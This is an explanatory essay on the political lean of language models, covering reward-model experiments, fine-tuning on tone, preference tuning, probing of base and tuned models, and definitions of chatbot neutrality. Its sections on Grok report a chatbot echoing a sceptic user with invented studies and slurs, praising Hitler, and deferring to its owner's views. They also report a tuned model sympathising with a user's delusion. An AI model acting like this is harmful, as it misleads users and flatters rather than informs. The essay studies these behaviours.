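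Fulay and colleagues started from Pythia base models of three sizes, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained copies of each on four sets of true and false statements:

- TruthfulQA, which has questions designed to draw false answers out of language models;
- FEVER, which has claims about people and things, based on Wikipedia;
- SciQ, which has science questions;
- a set of 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini, such as the claim that the Danube is the longest river in Africa.

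The models learned to score the true statement in each pair higher than the false one, and had no training on human preferences. Fulay and colleagues then had them score 13,855 pairs of political statements that GPT-3.5 had written. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement was that the law should require paid family leave, and the right-leaning one was that employers should decide.

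The left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of three model sizes and four training sets. The lean usually grew with model size. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, also found that larger language models agreed more with left-leaning German parties in their answers to the Wahl-O-Mat.

Fulay and colleagues also tested three reward models that other developers had trained on human preferences. All three leaned left, and again the larger ones leaned further. Those models differed in their training data as well as their size, so size may not explain the difference.

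To compare topics, the researchers used a regression, which estimates a baseline gap between left-leaning and right-leaning statements and then an adjustment for each topic. Adding the two gives the lean on that topic. In this table, a positive number means that the left-leaning statements scored higher:

| Topic | Reward models trained on human preferences | Reward models trained on true statements |
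|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +0.52 | +0.05 |
| Climate change | +1.37 | +0.07 |
| Renewable energy | +0.86 | +0.11 |
| Labour unions | +0.67 | +0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | +0.54 | +0.12 |
| Immigration | +0.35 | +0.10 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.48 | −0.15 |

The usual formula for reward models converts these gaps into rough probabilities. With a gap of 0.05, the model would rank the left-leaning statement higher about 51 percent of the time, so the baseline lean from training on true statements is very small. A gap of 0.52 corresponds to 63 percent. On climate change, the models trained on human preferences would rank the left-leaning statement higher about 80 percent of the time, and those trained on true statements about 52 percent.

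MIT News' *Study*, like the paper itself, lists climate among the topics where the lean was especially strong. That is true of the models trained on human preferences, but in the models trained on true statements, the lean on climate was not significantly different from the baseline. A preference for true statements therefore probably doesn't explain why the other models leaned so far left on climate.

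### Why would training on facts produce any lean?

Fulay and colleagues used keywords and GPT-3.5 to search the training sets for political content, the most obvious explanation for a political lean. They found it in about 2 percent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 percent of the other sets, and removed what they found before training. The removed items included 35 SciQ questions on climate change, one of which asked what is mainly to blame for recent warming. Climate facts in these sets therefore can't explain the small lean that remained, though Pythia's pretraining data certainly included text about climate change.

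The models might also have been responding to wording. Several of FEVER's false claims contain the word "only", and so does a right-leaning test statement about who should be allowed to marry. A model that learned to treat "only" as a sign of falsehood would then seem to lean left. To check, the researchers trained a simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It leaned in much the same way as the Pythia models on the set written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so wording probably explains the result there. Its lean didn't match theirs on the other three sets, but a three-word sequence can't capture the tone of a whole sentence, so subtler cues of style could still have contributed.

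The test statements may also have favoured the left. GPT-3.5 wrote the statements for both sides, and some of the right-leaning ones sound like an opponent's version of the view. One reads "individuals should rely on private vehicles", while the left-leaning statement paired with it supports accessible and affordable public transport, which few people would object to. Fulay and colleagues checked the statements with a small language model, which gave the left-leaning ones an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only 0.65 of being conservative.

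The table doesn't support another possible explanation for the left lean, that the left's statements are closer to the facts. If that were the reason, the lean should be strongest where the facts are clearest. But the models trained on true statements leaned furthest left on labour unions, which is mostly a dispute about interests and values, and they leaned right on the death penalty. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that a left lean is inevitable in aligned models, meaning roughly models trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. If honesty made it inevitable, one would expect a larger and more consistent effect than this.

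Models also lean left when they make things up. *Directional Hallucinations* (2026) had four models answer questions about news articles and examined the content they invented. When the article was right-leaning, 60 to 66 percent of the invented answers with a political lean were left-leaning. A preference for truth can't explain a lean in false statements. The lean could come from the classifier that labelled the answers, but it fits better with a habit the models learned from their training text.

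In Communications of the ACM's *Identifying Political Bias in AI*, Fulay similarly suggests that models may already connect truth with one side of politics, and that training on facts may then strengthen the connection. This is plausible because Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents on climate in OLMo 2's training text appealed to scientific authority more than right-leaning ones did. A model that learns to sound like a reliable source could also pick up some of the political views usually found in such sources.

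Later research supports part of this explanation. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that 10 leading open reward models inherited value biases from the language models they were built on. All 12 of Fulay and colleagues' combinations were built on Pythia, so a slant in Pythia could have shown up in nearly all of them. One way to test this would be to train Pythia to prefer the false statements. If Pythia connects truth with the left, this should move it to the right, but if it moves left again, the slant was probably there from the start.

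### The same facts in a different tone

Graham and colleagues ran another experiment that helps separate facts from how a writer presents them. They had Claude write three answers to each of 100 technical questions about food safety. One answer was accurate and scientific, one was meant to give the same facts in the voice of a wellness magazine, and one was false. For example, the false answer about how fast bacteria grow in food recommended trusting the senses over thermometers.

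The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and asked the copies about other subjects. A model grader scored the style of their answers from 0 (rigorous and evidence-based) to 1 (credulous, with appeals to intuition or ancestral wisdom). The table gives the original model's score and the change after each kind of training:

| Subject | Original score | Scientific answers | Wellness tone | False answers |
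|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.48 | +0.88 |
| Science in general | 0.06 | −0.03 | +0.24 | +0.91 |
| Parenting and education | 0.28 | −0.21 | +0.29 | +0.65 |
| Hobbies, games and practical skills | 0.34 | −0.27 | +0.27 | +0.59 |

Answers in a wellness tone made the model much more credulous in style, even though the answers were accurate. But in the published example, the wellness answer also leaves out most of the technical detail and describes the writer's own kitchen habits, so tone was not the only difference.

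The last row, answers about hobbies, was supposed to be a control. These answers had hardly moved in the economics experiment, but here they moved a great deal. After the scientific training they moved even more than answers about health, which had less room to fall because they started at 0.10. Part of the change must therefore be a general change in writing style. The grader also had instructions to ignore whether an answer was correct, so a higher score doesn't mean the model had started giving false information.

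A separate test suggests that the change went beyond style. Graham and colleagues gave the models 40 messages from users with dangerous delusions or plans, and scored how firmly the models pushed back, from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.74. The score rose to 0.82 after training on the scientific answers, and fell to 0.58 after the wellness tone and 0.10 after the false answers. When a user blamed a new 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, the original model corrected the mistake, while the one trained on the wellness tone mostly sympathised. Training on sales copy for food supplements lowered the score to 0.59, even though the copy contained only claims with research behind them, so a company could check all its training examples for accuracy and still end up with a less careful chatbot.

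Graham and colleagues ran their broadest test of how the food-safety answers affected political lean on Gemma 3 12B. The original model scored 0.58 on their scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Training on the scientific answers moved it slightly to the right, to 0.55, which is closer to the middle. The wellness and false answers had no clear effect on the average score. Dry, factual answers may teach a model to be more neutral in general, as the balanced economics answers seem to have done. The researchers measured GPT-4.1's political lean with leading questions about far-right views, and neither the scientific nor the wellness answers clearly changed it.

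No published study appears to have trained a model on climate science alone and then measured its politics. The food-safety experiment comes closest, and it found no clear shift to the left. But food safety is much less partisan than climate change, and writers probably attach political demands to it far less often.

Researchers could test this directly and inexpensively by fine-tuning three copies of a model. The first would train on findings from climate papers with no recommendations, the second on the same findings in a campaigner's voice, and the third on equally dry findings from geology. Researchers would ask all three about petrol cars, and about abortion and income tax to see whether any shift spread to other topics. If only the second copy moved left, the cause would be the campaigner's voice rather than the climate findings.

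### What chatbots tell users about climate change

Developers and users can both change what a chatbot says about the climate without training it on more climate text. In early 2025, reporters and scientists noticed that Grok 3 had become less definite than other chatbots about whether climate change is an urgent threat. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that Grok said the urgency depends on "perspective, geography, and timeframe". Asked again a few days later, it criticised "extreme rhetoric on both sides". Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University who has tested chatbots for years, said that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini repeated the scientific consensus.

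NCSE's *What We're Up Against* reports that Dessler suspected xAI had programmed Grok to give a "both sides" answer. None of the quoted answers denies that humans are causing the warming. They are about how urgent the problem is, which depends partly on values. But Grok treated "it's all a hoax," which is false, as one of two equal exaggerations.

By November 2025, Hausfather found Grok "surprisingly consistent" at giving accurate answers on climate change and other divisive scientific topics. That month, the campaign group Global Witness got very different answers from Grok. During COP30, the UN climate conference, the group tested ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok with two invented users, one with conventional scientific beliefs who trusted mainstream institutions and a sceptic who preferred alternative sources. The group's account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, says the chatbots'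 behaviour ranged from continuing to share scientific information to encouraging users to follow climate deniers.

Grok adapted to the sceptic the most. It called people at the conference "globalist parasites" and made up entire studies, according to The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025). Common Dreams (2025) reported that ChatGPT also recommended climate sceptics, but with a warning, and that Meta AI made similar recommendations to both users. Each chatbot's training was the same for both users, so the difference in Grok's answers must have come from what the user had told it, combined with how xAI had trained it to use such information.

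Global Witness's test of three chatbots with two rather extreme users is limited evidence. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (July 2026), a more systematic study, tested three open models with questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution in which the user already expressed doubt. It describes the models as robust, though in different ways. Some responses asserted the consensus in reaction to the doubt, while others only hedged their wording. The users in this study doubted one scientific claim at a time, whereas Global Witness gave its sceptic a whole outlook, including a distrust of mainstream institutions. A chatbot may keep to the scientific consensus when a user questions a single fact, but depart from it when everything it has been told about the user suggests that they want a different answer.

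## What developers change after general training

The changes a developer makes to a model after pretraining could remove a political lean it got from its training text, strengthen that lean, or leave it in place but keep it out of the model's answers. It is hard to tell from outside whether a lean has been removed or hidden, because the model gives balanced answers in both cases.

### How raters' choices become a model's answers

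Preference tuning can turn a mild preference among raters into a nearly unanimous answer. Developers normally train a model towards high-scoring answers while penalising it for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. If training finds the best trade-off, the new probability of an answer y is proportional to its old probability times a factor that depends on its score r(y):

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

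β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model calls a ban on petrol cars a good idea half the time and heavy-handed the other half. If 60 percent of raters prefer the first answer, that answer gets a score about 0.4 higher. With β at 1, the model ends up calling the ban a good idea 60 percent of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer that answer. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds become e⁴, or about 55 to 1, so the model calls the ban a good idea 98 percent of the time.

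OpenAI's early models showed a similar loss of variety. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. They compared the probability a model gave each option with the share of Americans who chose it. For a question with N options in order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", the score was

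alignment = 1 − W/(N − 1)

where W is the average number of steps along the scale that the model's answers would have to move to match the group's. If everyone in a group picks the first of four options and the model always picks the second, the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. These are the average scores for a base model and a tuned one:

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
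| Conservatives | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The base model, davinci, was equally close to liberals and conservatives, while the tuned model, text-davinci-003, was closer to liberals than to conservatives. But the tuned model was also further than the base model from all three groups, because it typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option. For example, it approved of Joe Biden more than 99 percent of the time, which exaggerates liberal opinion. On religion, its answers were closest to those of conservatives. Newer pretraining text could explain part of the shift, since OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a later base model than davinci.

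The raters are an obvious possible cause of the lean. OpenAI's tuned models came closest to the opinions of liberal, well-educated and well-paid Americans. According to OpenAI, the contractors who rated answers for an earlier research model were mostly young, often had a college degree, and included almost nobody over 65. Santurkar and colleagues note the resemblance but don't conclude that the raters caused the lean, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed who rated answers for its commercial models. The base models also matched the opinions of over-65s poorly, so a shortage of older raters can't fully explain why the tuned models do.

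Raters also follow guidelines. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* argues that the usual aims of this training correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. For example, a guideline to mark down answers that demean a group might favour left-coded language about race or gender even if every rater were conservative. Fulay and colleagues found that reward models trained on human preferences leaned clearly left, which would fit this argument. But reward models also inherit values from their base models, so the lean need not have come from raters or guidelines.

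The method can produce a political lean in either direction. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) used direct preference optimization to push two models left or right, by training them to prefer agreement or disagreement with political statements. The training was in English, but according to Lerner and Yvon, the new lean carried over to four other languages.

Preference tuning can also teach a model to refuse, which hides an opinion without changing it. In Rozado's 2024 tests, GPT-4 gave no usable answer on 33 percent of attempts, mostly because it said it had no political preferences. Rozado repeated each such question up to ten times, so GPT-4's scores came from the attempts on which it chose an answer. A chatbot could also favor one side without expressing a view, for example by writing essays for gun control but refusing to write them against it.

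### Why base models are hard to question

Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 conversational models and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. On the Political Compass, where −10 is furthest left or most libertarian, the conversational models averaged −3.69 on economics and −4.19 on social questions. The base models scored near the centre, which suggests that the conversational models' lean comes from later training.

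The base models scored near the centre, but so did a list of random answers. The base models gave invalid answers 42 percent of the time, and even their valid answers were hard to interpret. When Rozado used GPT-3.5 to match a sample of their responses to the tests' options, its matches agreed with his own only 56 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the conversational models. Rozado therefore calls the base-model results inconclusive.

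Incoherent answers can hide a real lean. If a model answers meaningfully on a share c of the questions and at random on the rest, then on a scale centred on zero

measured lean = c × real lean

A hypothetical base model with a lean of −4 that answers meaningfully only a quarter of the time will score −1. Fine-tuning that only taught it to answer questions would then move its score to −4, and a researcher might conclude that fine-tuning had made it left-wing. Rozado accepts that a lean from pretraining could have become visible only after politically neutral fine-tuning.

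A base model also has no single political voice. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) had the base version of Llama 3.1 8B complete partial sentences. It wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people", but that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". When the opening words named the conservative Heritage Foundation, the model continued in the foundation's voice. A base model's quiz score is an average over many imagined authors, and small changes in wording can change which one it imitates. Lerner and Yvon cite a 2026 study by Labat and colleagues, who concluded that surveys can't measure a base model's bias because its answers vary too much with the phrasing.

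### Does the lean appear before or after tuning?

Studies that rely on models' answers tend to find a stronger political lean after tuning. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) classified 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that tuned models were generally further left, although the measurements were often unstable.

The results change when base models can write freely instead of choosing an option. In Rozado's 2025 comparison, base models again scored near the centre on political quizzes but leaned mildly left on three other measures. Their wording was closer to that of Democrats in Congress than to that of Republicans, their policy recommendations were mostly left-leaning, and they wrote more warmly about left-leaning public figures. The conversational models leaned further left on all three measures.

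Studies of the training text and of perplexity also suggest that a model's political leanings come from pretraining. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's stances kept the same direction after tuning, and Lerner and Yvon found that tuning hardly changed which parties' language a model predicts well. Neither result rules out a contribution from later stages. Perplexity measures familiarity with a party's language. In Ceron and colleagues' study, OLMo 3's fine-tuning examples expressed significantly stronger positions on five of the eight policies than the four pretraining collections studied, combined.

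The most likely explanation is that pretraining leaves a mild left lean and later training makes it stronger, or at least more consistent. How much each stage contributes is still unknown. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a base model only on questions about subjects such as arithmetic and cooking, then asking it about politics. If it leaned as far left as the developer's own chatbot, the developer's choice of examples and raters would have added little to the lean.

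### Removed or hidden?

Tam looked inside Llama 3.1 8B for traces of partisanship that tuning might have left behind. In earlier work with 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, researchers had found a direction in the tuned model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. A text's position along that direction is

s = h · ω

where h is the model's activity at one layer, a list of 4,096 numbers, and ω is the direction. Positive scores mean that the activity looks more like the activity for a Republican tweet.

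On 84 sentence openings, the base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, while the tuned model's stayed between −0.01 and 0.39. The text changed similarly, with the tuned model describing Medicare for All as a proposed reform and calling abortion access a complex topic with arguments on both sides.

Tam then altered both versions' internal activity while they were writing. A push towards anti-Biden rhetoric made the base version call federal diversity programmes "a joke", but the tuned version still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that tuning left the model's partisan knowledge in place but disconnected it from the output. The disconnection seems incomplete, because in the earlier work a push along the whole Republican–Democratic direction made the tuned model reverse its stances.

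This is reasonable evidence that tuning hides partisanship, but it doesn't establish that the tuned model has a hidden lean towards one side. Even a neutral chatbot needs to recognise partisan language, for instance to summarise a party's manifesto. Some of the base version's partisan sentences leaned left and others leaned right, so tuning suppressed a range of partisan views rather than a consistent left lean. Tam also acknowledges that the direction came from the tuned model, so scores along it may not measure partisanship in the base version. The experiment covers only one small model, from 2024.

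### Training a character

Anthropic has published more than most developers about how it tries to shape a chatbot's politics. Since early 2024, it has used a method called character training, which works in four steps:

1. Anthropic writes down traits it wants Claude to have, as statements in the first person.
2. Claude writes several answers to messages that bear on a trait.
3. Claude ranks those answers by how well they fit the trait.
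4. Anthropic trains a reward model on the rankings, then uses its scores to train Claude.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) quotes traits that Claude should have. One is to answer so that someone could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal", and another is to acknowledge "the importance of traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints".

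With this method, Anthropic relies less on contractors' tastes and more on written traits that outsiders can read and criticise. But Claude has to interpret the traits, and its interpretation depends on what it learned earlier. One trait is to avoid strong partisan stances on issues that Claude believes are complex and on which reasonable people can disagree, but it doesn't list those issues. If pretraining text portrays one side of a dispute as plainly unreasonable, a model could learn to take the other side and still satisfy the trait.

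Anthropic also puts its rules on political topics into Claude's system prompt. The company says the prompt can make a substantial difference but isn't foolproof, and that businesses building their own products on Claude don't have to follow the same standards. Claude scored well on Anthropic's test of even-handedness, but it had both the character training and the system prompt, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Most of the traits targeted in character training concern what Claude says, and a model could meet them by not stating an opinion it holds.

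### Gemini's images and Grok's instructions

A correction can also go too far. In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's ability to make images of people after it drew Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It began restoring the feature that August. The developer's adjustment caused this error, and a better balance in the original training images might not have prevented it.

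Grok is the best-documented case of a developer trying to move a chatbot to the right. Musk announced it in 2023 as a truth-seeking alternative to chatbots he considered "woke". In Rozado's 2025 ranking, an early version was the second least biased of the conversational models, but it still leaned moderately left.

Several of the known changes to Grok in 2025 were to its instructions, not its training. In February, users found a line in its system prompt that told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok started mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed another unauthorised change to the prompt and began publishing its prompts.

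In July, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler", within days of xAI telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well supported. xAI deleted posts, withdrew the instruction and apologised. It said that outdated instructions, active for 16 hours, had led Grok to echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. Later that month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering, and xAI then told it to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

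These episodes show that a few sentences can quickly change a chatbot's output in ways its developer struggles to predict. None of them made Grok consistently conservative. When the Washington Post tested it in June 2026, its answers were still wholly left-leaning more often than wholly right-leaning.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in role-played conversations and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Grok averaged −7.8, further right than the other seven, which averaged between +19 and +39. But Grok's scores varied so much across the 20 scenarios that the 95 percent interval runs from about −22 to +7, which includes the centre. Grok is probably to the right of its main rivals, but whether it counts as right-wing depends on the questions asked.

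### Comparing models by country and company

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tried to explain chatbots' political differences by looking at who made them. Their study, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, covered 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East, and appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026.

The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 public figures, such as politicians and activists, instead of giving it a political quiz. Each model did this in as many of the six official UN languages as it supports. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how positive or negative the writer probably was about the person. They also tagged each person with ideas that person supported or opposed, such as environmentalism or free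 markets. The average rating for a tag shows how favorably a model writes about people with that tag.

Western models were relatively favourable to people tagged with human rights, equality and minority groups, while Russian models were relatively favourable to people tagged with support for Russia and for traditional morality. American models answering in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

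Models from the same country also differed. Among American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people with progressive causes, while Grok was more favourable to supporters of national sovereignty and central authority. In China, Alibaba's model was friendlier to the United States and Europe than Baidu's, which serves mainly the Chinese market. In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026), Tijl De Bie, who worked on the study, says the models' viewpoints align "fairly strikingly" with what people commonly take to be their creators' views.

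That fits Google and xAI better than the other companies. Buyl and colleagues found that the models from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled Grok, while Meta's resembled Gemini. This would surprise anyone who expected Anthropic's model to share the liberal ideology that David Sacks accuses the company of having. The study also used an early version of Grok, from before the changes of 2025.

Even a clear difference between Chinese and American models doesn't show whether training text or developers' later choices caused it. A Chinese company probably trains on more Chinese text than an American one, and some of that text comes from state media. It also hires different raters, writes different guidelines and has to obey Chinese law. Any of these differences could make its model colder towards a dissident. Asking every model in the same language doesn't solve the problem, because a model's answers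 in English can still reflect what it learned from Chinese text.

The measurements add some uncertainty. Each model rated its own descriptions, so two models could describe a dissident equally warmly and still give different scores. Each region's average also partly reflects which languages its models support.

Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models. They suggest that design choices matter as well as the language of the training text, but they count selecting that text as a design choice. A developer that filters out state propaganda before pretraining has influenced the model's politics through its training text. Researchers could isolate the later stages by comparing chatbots that different companies have built on the same open base model, since these would all share the same pretraining.

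## What political neutrality can mean, and what US rules require

Developers say they want neutral chatbots, but they don't all mean the same thing. Anthropic trains Claude not to sound conservative or liberal, while xAI told Grok to rely on its own analysis, which could easily lead it to take a side. The US government has its own definition, which it now writes into contracts.

The choice of definition matters because some questions, such as "Should the United States admit fewer immigrants?", depend largely on values, while others, such as "Are humans causing climate change?", have factual answers.

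### Six definitions

| Definition | Should the US admit fewer immigrants? | Are humans causing climate change? |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion voiced | Gives background but no recommendation | Says yes if this counts as a fact, declines if it counts as an opinion |
| Equal space for both sides | One paragraph for each side | One paragraph for climate scientists, one for sceptics |
| Equal quality of help | Writes equally good speeches for and against | Writes equally good essays for and against, though one would be wrong |
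| Each side described as it would describe itself (the Ideological Turing Test) | Presents cuts as a way to protect wages, not as dislike of foreigners | States the sceptics' case as they would, and may then reject it |
| Accuracy, whichever side it favours | Reports the evidence on wages and taxes, leaves the choice open | Says yes |
| Approval by users | Gives the answer that both sides accept most | Gives the answer that both sides accept most, true or not |

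Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, distinguish two ways a chatbot can withhold an opinion. It can refuse the question, or avoid it by giving related information instead of an answer. Avoiding a question neutrally can be difficult. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the chatbot replies that the current share is 30 percent, some users would take that as approval of the figure. Refusal can also do harm, for example if members of a minority ask about their legal rights and get no answer.

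The Fairness Doctrine, introduced in 1949, once required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views, a rule similar to equal space. *AI's Political Architecture* says many people believe it led stations to avoid such issues altogether. Equal space works tolerably well for immigration, where both sides have a large following and a serious case. But it would give the few papers that dissent on the cause of global warming as much room as the rest of the literature, and a reader might conclude that scientists are evenly split.

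One definition of neutrality is equal quality of help across paired requests, the idea behind Anthropic's measure of even-handedness. If one user wants a speech for cutting immigration and another wants one for raising it, the two speeches should be equally good, whatever view the chatbot would give if asked. This definition offers little guidance when one of the two users wants an argument for something false.

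The Ideological Turing Test covers only how a chatbot describes other people's views. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) quotes John Stuart Mill's similar advice to engage with opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form". One difficulty is that a side is rarely a single group. Someone who wants less immigration to protect wages may not recognise their own view in the case made by someone who wants to preserve a national culture.

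Accuracy is the only definition in the table that firmly settles the climate question, but it isn't enough for the immigration question. Stray (2025) points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that there are many ways to deceive people with true facts. A chatbot that answered every question about immigration with a list of real crimes by immigrants would be accurate but badly slanted.

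Stray also rejects the idea that a neutral chatbot should never change anyone's mind. A developer could train for this by measuring users' voting intentions before and after a conversation and penalising any shift. But this would train the chatbot to keep people's opinions where they were, perhaps by hiding important facts or lying, so users who started with a mistaken belief would probably keep it.

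### Maximum equal approval

Stray's own proposal, "maximum equal approval", is a precise version of the last definition in the table. On a controversial topic, a chatbot should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would call fair to their view, with equal approval from both sides.

Stray and colleagues later put the rule in mathematical form and tested it with ratings from 7,434 Americans. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' approval of an answer. The rule first discards any answer if another has higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. From the remaining answers, called the Pareto frontier, it picks the one with the smallest gap in approval, |s₁ − s₂|.

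Suppose a chatbot has three possible answers to the immigration question, with these invented approval ratings:

| Answer | Approval among people who want fewer immigrants | Approval among people who don't | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| B | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| C | 30% | 30% | 0 |

C drops out first because both sides prefer A and B to it. A and B stay in because each is more popular than the other with one side. Both have an average approval of 55 percent, so a rule based on averages couldn't choose between them. B wins because the gap between the two sides' approval is zero. If the rule used only the gap, C would tie with B, and a chatbot could score well by giving answers that both sides dislike equally.

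Following the rule can mean losing a lot of approval on one side to gain a little on the other. If B didn't exist and the only alternative to A were an answer that 41 percent of each side approved of, that answer would win under the rule, even though approval would fall by 29 points on one side and rise by only one on the other. Stray and colleagues allow for other kinds of balance, such as approval in proportion to the size of each side.

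Approval can also depend on things other than fairness. If one side distrusts AI in general, it will rate every answer lower, and the rule will favour answers that lean towards that side to compensate. Stray and colleagues recognised this risk, but in their study the two sides' approval of balanced answers differed by less than five points on average.

A more serious problem is that the rule can pick a false answer when one side is factually wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chatbot can give two answers about the cause of climate change. The first is that humans are causing it, and 90 percent of people who accept the science approve of that answer, as do 15 percent of those who don't. The second is that scientists are divided, and 50 percent of each group approve of it. Both answers are on the Pareto frontier, and the rule picks the false one because its gap is zero.

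Stray and colleagues avoid this by limiting the rule to disputes about values. It applies to whether people favour carbon taxes, for example, but not to whether climate change is occurring. But an answer about carbon taxes can also contain a false claim about the climate, which might make the answer more popular with one side.

A better fix is to remove inaccurate answers before applying the rule. In the climate example, a third answer might say that humans are causing the warming, then take the sceptics' main objections seriously and explain what researchers found when they checked them. If 80 percent of one group and 35 percent of the other approved, this answer would be chosen over the blunter true one, because the gap would be 45 points instead of 75. The chatbot would then be limited to accurate answers, with approval affecting only how it says them. Somebody would still have to judge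 which answers are accurate, so the dispute over what is true would remain, though on immigration or carbon taxes it would concern only part of the answer.

Stray and colleagues argue for the rule on the grounds that neutrality helps an AI model earn the trust of both sides, as a mediator in a conflict must. They think one model that everyone trusts is better than several that each have the trust of only one camp. They accept that some AI systems will be built for advocacy, but want neutral ones to exist alongside them.

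### Can a chatbot be neutral at all?

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible under any definition. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. Taking a middle position still means taking a position, and staying silent tends to help the stronger side. Nobody could confirm that a chatbot was neutral, because its effects on politics are uncertain and outsiders can't fully know its developer's intentions.

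Neutrality is also technically difficult because people with political views write the training text and rate the answers. Chance affects which words a chatbot produces, so even one that is balanced on average can give a particular user a slanted answer. Brookings also calls true neutrality unattainable, and opposes both political demands for neutrality and efforts to build rival conservative chatbots.

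Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that developers should give up on neutrality. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". The impossibility argument shows that every answer will favour someone, but not that all answers are equally slanted. For example, a chatbot that writes speeches for both parties is more neutral than one that writes them for only one.

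Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. For a single answer, a chatbot can refuse, avoid the question, present all reasonable views, or take a side and label the answer as slanted. A whole system can treat every user alike, mirror each user's politics, or come with a public account of its biases, which they imagine as a "Political Nutrition Label". The eighth way is to have many chatbots with different leanings, as with newspapers, so that users can compare them or choose one that suits them.

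Some of these meanings of neutrality conflict. A chatbot can't both mirror its users and treat them all alike, because mirroring would mean telling a conservative and a progressive different things about immigration. On climate, mirroring could mean telling sceptics they are right, much as Grok did when Global Witness tested it with an invented sceptic.

Choosing between these methods also requires value judgements. Fisher and colleagues drew a flow chart for choosing, but they acknowledge that it has trouble with "Is climate change caused by human activity?" because people can interpret its steps differently. They also decided that a chatbot should answer questions about the rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights without balancing different views. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, presented several views in 69 percent of its answers to such questions. Whether that was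 too cautious or properly neutral depends on whether one regards those rights as settled.

### The executive order and the memo

The US government's definition comes from Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The order applies to language models that federal agencies buy and sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The first, truth-seeking, is close to the accuracy definition. Models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

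The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

If a model leans left because most of the political writing in its pretraining data does, and nobody at the company wanted that, the developer has not broken the ban on intentional bias. The model might still fail the broader requirement to be a neutral tool. The exception for judgements that users can find out about is wide enough that a company that openly described its chatbot's slant might satisfy the rule for developers, though it would be hard to call the chatbot neutral.

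The details came on 11 December 2025 in memo M-26-04, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses of the model;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores;
- guides or other resources for users;
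- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles.

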